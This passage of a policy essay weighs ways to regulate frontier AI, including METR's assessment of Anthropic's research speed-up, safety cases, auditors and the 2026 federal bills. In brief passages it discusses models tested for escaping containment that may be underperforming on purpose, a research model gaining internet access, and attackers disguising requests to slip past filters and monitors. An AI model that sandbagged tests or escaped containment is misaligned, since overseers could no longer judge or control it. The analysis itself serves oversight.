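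These limits make a legal pass mark hard to write. IDx could test its eye-disease software on patients whose diagnoses experts had already confirmed, but nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model can do to check testers' findings against. A regulator could still set a useful rule based on positive results, such as requiring extra safeguards once a model completes a certain dangerous task. But it couldn't treat a failure to complete the task as proof that the model was safe.

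### METR inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR did a much deeper study of Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because AI that improves AI could leave people little time to notice new dangers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

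METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. One index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

That range is too wide for an outsider to tell whether research has sped up a little or a lot. METR had better evidence, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted, and describe in general terms what was missing.

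Access to recent internal models changed the results even where the method stayed the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including them raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up.

METR also compared two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),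 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Even a skilled official would have found it hard to judge whether they had from the public version alone.

Reviewers needed skill in weighing evidence as well as access to it, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff had shown this skill in May, when METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but has no clear penalty for an honest assessment with a weak argument, so a state office could have no clear legal basis for objecting to a report like this.

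METR had no legal right to any of this access, and British politicians have none either. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* because the details could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Even if he gets one, his committee will need people who can interpret it.

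SB 53 has the same gap. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. An investigator might later obtain that version, but the law does not require developers to send it routinely to the emergency office.

### A field where governments already had experts

Governments were better prepared for a different AI finding. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had told the US government first and kept their methods secret.

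Three days earlier, US security agencies had warned about the discoveries without naming the companies. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to newer encryption faster (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On 3 December, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He judged that criminals were unlikely to be able to exploit it.

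The two agencies could say this with some authority because their governments have employed mathematicians to make and break codes for generations, since long before any AI company needed someone to report to. A government can therefore be very good at judging one ability of a frontier model and poor at judging another.

The case is limited evidence of state skill. The British agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels and has not said how much of the mathematics it checked itself. The companies found the weaknesses, or at least disclosed them first. A claimed weakness in a code is also unusually easy to check, because an expert can follow the argument or try the attack, but that expert couldn't show that a model will never find another weakness.

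These agencies also do not regulate AI developers. They can tell people to replace vulnerable encryption, but none of the four frontier laws gives them a say in whether a company may release the model that found the problem. The US Commerce Department may be trying to build similar skill in AI testing. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the department's standards institute, which also publishes the newer encryption standards, launched a platform in July 2026 that grades models on data their developers have not seen.

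### Why legislators chose process rules

The legislative record shows bargaining most clearly. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that SB 53 is narrower than earlier Californian proposals, which would have required third-party audits and, for some AI, a "kill switch". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one of these, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, when he signed SB 53 a year later he presented it as a model of "well-balanced" policy for other states.

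New York's law also became weaker. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have let the attorney general read the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. A measurable standard would have met that objection, but she and the legislature agreed to align the Act with California's law instead. At the time, a presidential order threatened to withhold broadband money from states that regulated AI.

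This history counts against the capacity view, because New York weakened the rule while giving the job to a regulator with more relevant staff. The three state laws also use much the same text, even though the reports go to emergency agencies in two states and a financial regulator in the third. The three laws should count as roughly one piece of evidence, since New York and Illinois largely copied California.

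France, Germany and Italy argued in late 2023 that developers of these models should mostly regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The EU's final AI Act also looks like a compromise, because it kept binding duties but left much of the detail to a code that the Commission wrote with outside experts and industry.

But bargaining doesn't explain why even the strict drafts had no pass mark, because lobbyists can't have removed a numerical limit that nobody had proposed. SB 1047 combined a duty of reasonable care with a shutdown requirement, which is a design rule. New York's ban on unreasonable risk was closer to a general duty than to an outcome rule, because it named no test that a developer had to pass. Immature measurement better explains the lack of a pass mark, since legislators would have struggled to find a test whose result they could safely write into law.

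The findings at the start of SB 53 fit this explanation. The legislature noted that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient, and that the government needed timely and accurate information. It seems to have wanted to learn about the risks before deciding what level to allow. SB 53 also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, but does not require it to propose tests.

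The weak-capacity explanation has the least direct support in the record. Legislators may have ruled out a testing duty because they knew no state office could enforce it, but they didn't give that reason. Illinois offers the closest thing to direct support. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the state's delay until 2028 gives auditors time to build expertise. Britain is the hardest case for the capacity view, because it has had a public body that can test frontier models since 2023 and still has no law that makes developers pass a test or even publish a plan.

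## Writing frontier AI rules while capacity is still being built

If a legislature wants to regulate frontier models now, it has to write rules for a regulator that may not be able to enforce them for years. How much this matters depends on the form of the rule. Suppose, for example, that legislators worry a model could give someone with no training in biology serious help towards making a biological weapon.

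### One danger, four rules

| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | What the regulator must be able to do | What happens if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | File a report before release on how it tested for this danger | Know which models are coming out and check that each has a report | Developers skip reports and nobody notices |
| Judged process | Look for ways the model could help, test for them, add safeguards, and persuade the regulator that the remaining risk is acceptable | Spot a missing danger or a weak test, and refuse the release | Weak plans get official approval |
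| Outcome | Show in a trial that the model barely improves novices' results on a harmless stand-in task | Choose the task, run or supervise the trial, and repeat it when the model changes | Dangerous models pass |
| Design | Install a named safeguard, such as a filter on certain biology questions | Know which safeguards work, and change the requirement when they stop working | Developers keep a filter that people have learned to get round |

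Almost any agency could enforce the documentation rule, but a developer could comply by running a poor test and describing it honestly. The rule would be more useful if it also required developers to keep the raw results and a copy of the model they tested. Experts the agency hired two years later could then redo the old tests and find out which reports to distrust.

The regulator needs biologists as well as people who test AI models for the judged process rule. A biologist might object that a developer had only given its model written exam questions, which are weak evidence of how much practical help the model could give. An AI tester might object that the developer had tested a version that refuses dangerous questions, although users often find ways around refusals.

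The outcome rule needs a comparison group. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, suggests one, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available from public sources other than general-purpose AI models. One group of novices would therefore use the internet without AI, and the other would use both the internet and the model.

Suppose 10 per cent of the first group complete the stand-in task, and the model really raises this to 20 per cent. If the regulator puts 100 people in each group and accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly flagging a harmless model, it will miss the doubling more than a third of the time. With 300 in each group, the miss rate falls to about 4 per cent.

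The law could instead make the developer prove that the increase is below 5 percentage points. The test would then need about 450 people in each group for a model that gives no help to have a four in five chance of passing. Either way, somebody has to recruit hundreds of people for each important release and decide whether success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one.

An inspector could confirm in an afternoon that a developer had installed the filter. Choosing the filter and noticing when it has become useless take more skill. A small expert group could do both for every developer, just as scientists set the *Salmonella* limits for every meat plant, but an agency without such a group would probably leave the same filter in the rule for years.

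### What it takes to judge a safety case

Some developers already write something like the judged process rule for themselves. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had introduced safety cases, like those Britain requires from offshore oil operators. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days that autumn, after a research model gained limited internet access.

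HSE can refuse an oil operator's safety case, but OpenAI decides for itself whether its own safety case is good enough. OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If a regulator had to decide, it could easily time this, but it would need to know what a model could do in 35 seconds to judge whether that was fast enough.

OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test whether they can escape their containment. If they keep failing, the containment may be good, the models may be bad at this kind of work, or they may be performing below their ability. An assessor would have to ask for evidence that rules out the last two explanations.

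In a safety case for the biological danger, a developer might claim that a filter misses only 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and that monitoring misses only 1 in 100 of those that get through. If the two fail independently, 1 dangerous request in 10,000 succeeds. But someone skilled at disguising requests may get them past both, and nearly all of that person's requests could then succeed. Separately written versions of the same software failed together for much the same reason. A regulator needs staff who would notice the assumption of independence and ask for both safeguards to be tested against the same skilled attackers.

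### Broad principles first

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that policymakers first require developers to follow broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers complied, while governments urgently built up regulatory capacity. The requirements would then probably become more specific, though some could be specific from the start.

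Their case is strong if their assumptions hold. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve these practices but lack the right incentives. Under these conditions, a detailed rule could soon be out of date, and developers might follow it without thinking about safety.

The choice between principles and rules is about how specific a requirement is, not whether it concerns process or outcome.

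| | Broad principle | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Process** | Manage the risk of biological misuse responsibly | Have two outside teams test each model for 200 hours under a published protocol |
| **Outcome** | Do not release a model that gives novices serious help towards a biological weapon | In a set trial, the model may raise novices' success rate by no more than 5 percentage points |

A regulator could follow the whole plan and still write only process rules. Rules that become more specific as capacity grows would therefore not confirm the hypothesis that capacity leads to outcome rules.

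The plan is difficult because the regulator has to do the hardest work at the beginning. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles cost more to enforce than specific rules, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Their plan therefore relies on the assumption that regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible for a technology that changes every few months, since an assessor can react to what a company has done. It was not true of the US Department of Agriculture in 1996, which could set and run a *Salmonella* test but could not judge hazard plans. Britain built a staff of offshore assessors within a few years, so the plan can work if a government pays for the staff, but otherwise developers will decide what "safe and secure" means.

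### Supervisors who stay with one company

Another way to build capacity is to copy bank supervision and assign a permanent team of officials to each large developer. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Officials overseeing an AI developer could have a standing right to see internal test results, question staff and attend meetings, whether or not they worked on site.

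A permanent team inside the company would suit a developer whose most dangerous model may be one it hasn't released. Unlike METR, which had eleven weeks inside Anthropic, a permanent team would already have known the company and its data, and might have noticed its research speeding up as it happened. The team could also follow up a surprising test result the next day instead of waiting for the next yearly report.

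*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of US companies at the frontier at five to ten. A team of 20 for each would require 100 to 200 people, which is manageable, since Britain's AI Security Institute has already hired technical staff on that scale. Recruiting these people would be harder than funding their posts, because developers want to hire them too.

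That competition also makes the arrangement risky. Officials who spend years with one company may hope to work there, or come to see things its way, as Europe's local bank supervisors seem to have done with larger banks. The officials also have wide discretion over what to pursue. An AI regulator could rotate its staff and have a separate team compare all the developers on one subject at a time. With both remedies, the regulator loses some of the detailed knowledge of one company that a permanent team is meant to provide.

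### Private certifiers

A government that can't hire enough experts could let private bodies do the work. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a government commission license several private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Joining would be voluntary. A developer that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

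Competing certifiers could try different methods and drop those that didn't work, which would be hard for a single agency. Ball expects AI to change how people write and enforce standards, and thinks small private teams would find the best ways to use it. The commission would need fewer experts than a full regulator because it would judge a handful of certifiers rather than every model.

Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $1 billion. The developer gains by choosing the lenient certifier if the chance of revocation is below 2 per cent a year. If the commission acts only after a disaster, and disasters are expected less than once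 in 50 years, the threat won't deter developers. The commission has to find bad audits before anything goes wrong, which takes the kind of skill the scheme was meant to save. The commission might also hesitate to punish careful developers for a certifier's failure to control a careless one.

Ball considers independence a key challenge, since the certifiers would need people from the industry they check. He suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

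Another problem is that the protection covers a developer even when a novice customer misuses its model to make a biological weapon. Ball allows that legislators could limit full protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million in damage. Developers would then still fear lawsuits over the largest harms, where that fear matters most, though no company could pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe.

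### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan address how the law should decide whom to regulate. They would regulate any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, instead of using a computing threshold like California's.

Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, did better at mathematics and coding than many larger ones because it had learned to reason before answering. Training compute is also hard to define, since a law would have to specify whether it includes failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would be worse than one based on training compute, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

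In one of their examples, about biological weapons, a company has a very capable AI agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither might pose much risk alone, but together they could. A regulator would be more likely to notice this if it examined the company's activities as a whole rather than one model at a time.

A spending threshold would also let a regulator focus its few officials on a few companies, and almost anyone can check from a company's accounts whether it meets the threshold. Companies could try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one.

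The proposal is weakest if dangerous abilities become cheap to develop. If a company can build a model that helps novices make weapons while spending only $50 million, the rule doesn't cover that company. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection and admit they have no very good answer. They also take no position on what covered companies should have to do, which could range from disclosure to oversight as strict as that of nuclear plants. Their proposal could make any of the four draft rules easier to enforce, but it doesn't help in choosing among them.

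### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Third-party auditors are the most popular way for regulators to borrow technical capacity, and Illinois will require them for large frontier developers from 2028. The best experiment on how to make such auditors honest took place in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, the state's high court had required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

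Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59 per cent did. The auditors put 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

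The researchers and the Board then changed the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, over two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
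- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting better auditors.

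Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this estimate, and limiting the influence of the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limit rose only from 57 to 60 per cent, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, probably because the Board kept its harshest penalties for them. It cut off power or threatened closure in over 70 per cent of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but under 10 per cent of those against plants less than 1.5 times over it.

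Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably mattered, because reported pollution jumped when it began. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. But they warn that auditors might have started to collude with the engineers who checked them if the reform had gone on longer.

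### How far this carries over to AI

AI auditors face much the same conflict of interest. An auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to please its client, and auditors that compete on price have a reason to skip work. A government wouldn't need to understand much about AI to assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from a central fund.

The back-checks carry over less well to AI. The engineers in Gujarat could repeat a reading at the same outlet with the same equipment, so a large gap between the two readings usually meant that the auditor had cheated. If one team finds that a model can help with a dangerous task and another finds that it can't, the second team may just be worse at prompting it. Paying auditors a bonus for agreement might even lead them to copy each other.

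A regulator could test auditors more fairly by using a model whose abilities it already knows. A developer could train a version with a harmless hidden skill, and the regulator could see which auditors found it. This would measure the auditors' ability as well as their honesty, but only for skills that somebody had thought to hide.

The small number of developers also weakens random checks. An audit team in Gujarat could handle up to 15 plants a year. If each report had a 20 per cent chance of being checked, a team that falsified all 15 had a 96 per cent chance of having at least one checked. For an AI auditor with three clients, the chance would be 49 per cent, so the regulator would have to check a larger share of reports. Random assignment is also less useful when only two or three organisations can do the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time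 to learn a client's business, as an AI company's auditor certainly would.

More honest reports changed what plants did only because the Board could punish the plants. The Board also had a limit for each pollutant, so it knew how to act on an accurate reading. An AI regulator with an honest audit of the biological danger would still have to decide how much help from a model was too much. The experiment therefore supports using outsiders to take measurements, but it gives little reason to think a government can rely on them to judge what the measurements mean.

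### The federal bills of 2026

The FRONTIER Act is one of two proposals in Congress that would borrow capacity in different ways. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July. Its duties would increase with a developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

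Large developers would have to publish a risk framework and hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow it. The developer and auditor could have no financial interest in each other, but the developer would still choose the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat. Licensed "independent verification organisations" would also assess very large developers, defined as those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

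A verifier seeking a licence would have to show the Commerce Department that it was independent of the industry and submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications. The department would have to revoke the licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete. It would also have to do so if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fathom, an advocacy group where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, praises the bill for setting one public standard without writing one particular testing method into law.

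However, it is very hard to measure whether a developer has met that standard, which requires reducing the risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and might contribute to a disaster costing $10 trillion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster means $10 billion in expected harm, so the model passes, but a 1 in 50 chance means $200 billion, so it fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish these two chances. The department would have only 180 days to write the licensing rules, and to apply them it would need officials who could tell a good testing plan from a bad one.

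The bill also uses both kinds of threshold, since it covers only companies that spend a lot and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so if cheap models became able to help novices make weapons, Congress would have to pass another law to cover companies below the thresholds. Some companies think the approach already goes too far, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the auditing and data-sharing duties in the June draft.

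Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would also rely on outside evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), they would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. But Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. He cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

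Gujarat's old system had the same weakness, and banning payment for a particular result would not remove it. A developer could pay every evaluator the same fee regardless of the findings and still not rehire the strict ones. Anthropic's draft does have an advantage, because it could start before the government knew enough to license evaluators. A department with few experts might also license evaluators for their impressive credentials or for political reasons, and a licence would then give the public false confidence.

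The two bills also differ on what happens after a bad finding. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by emergency order if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. That protects developers from an official who acts for political reasons, but it gives the hardest technical decision to a judge who may know less about AI than either side. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates.

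Both bills would override the state frontier AI laws, including the one in Illinois. If Congress passed either before 2028, Illinois's auditors might never start work, and the country would lose an early chance to see whether they did the job well.
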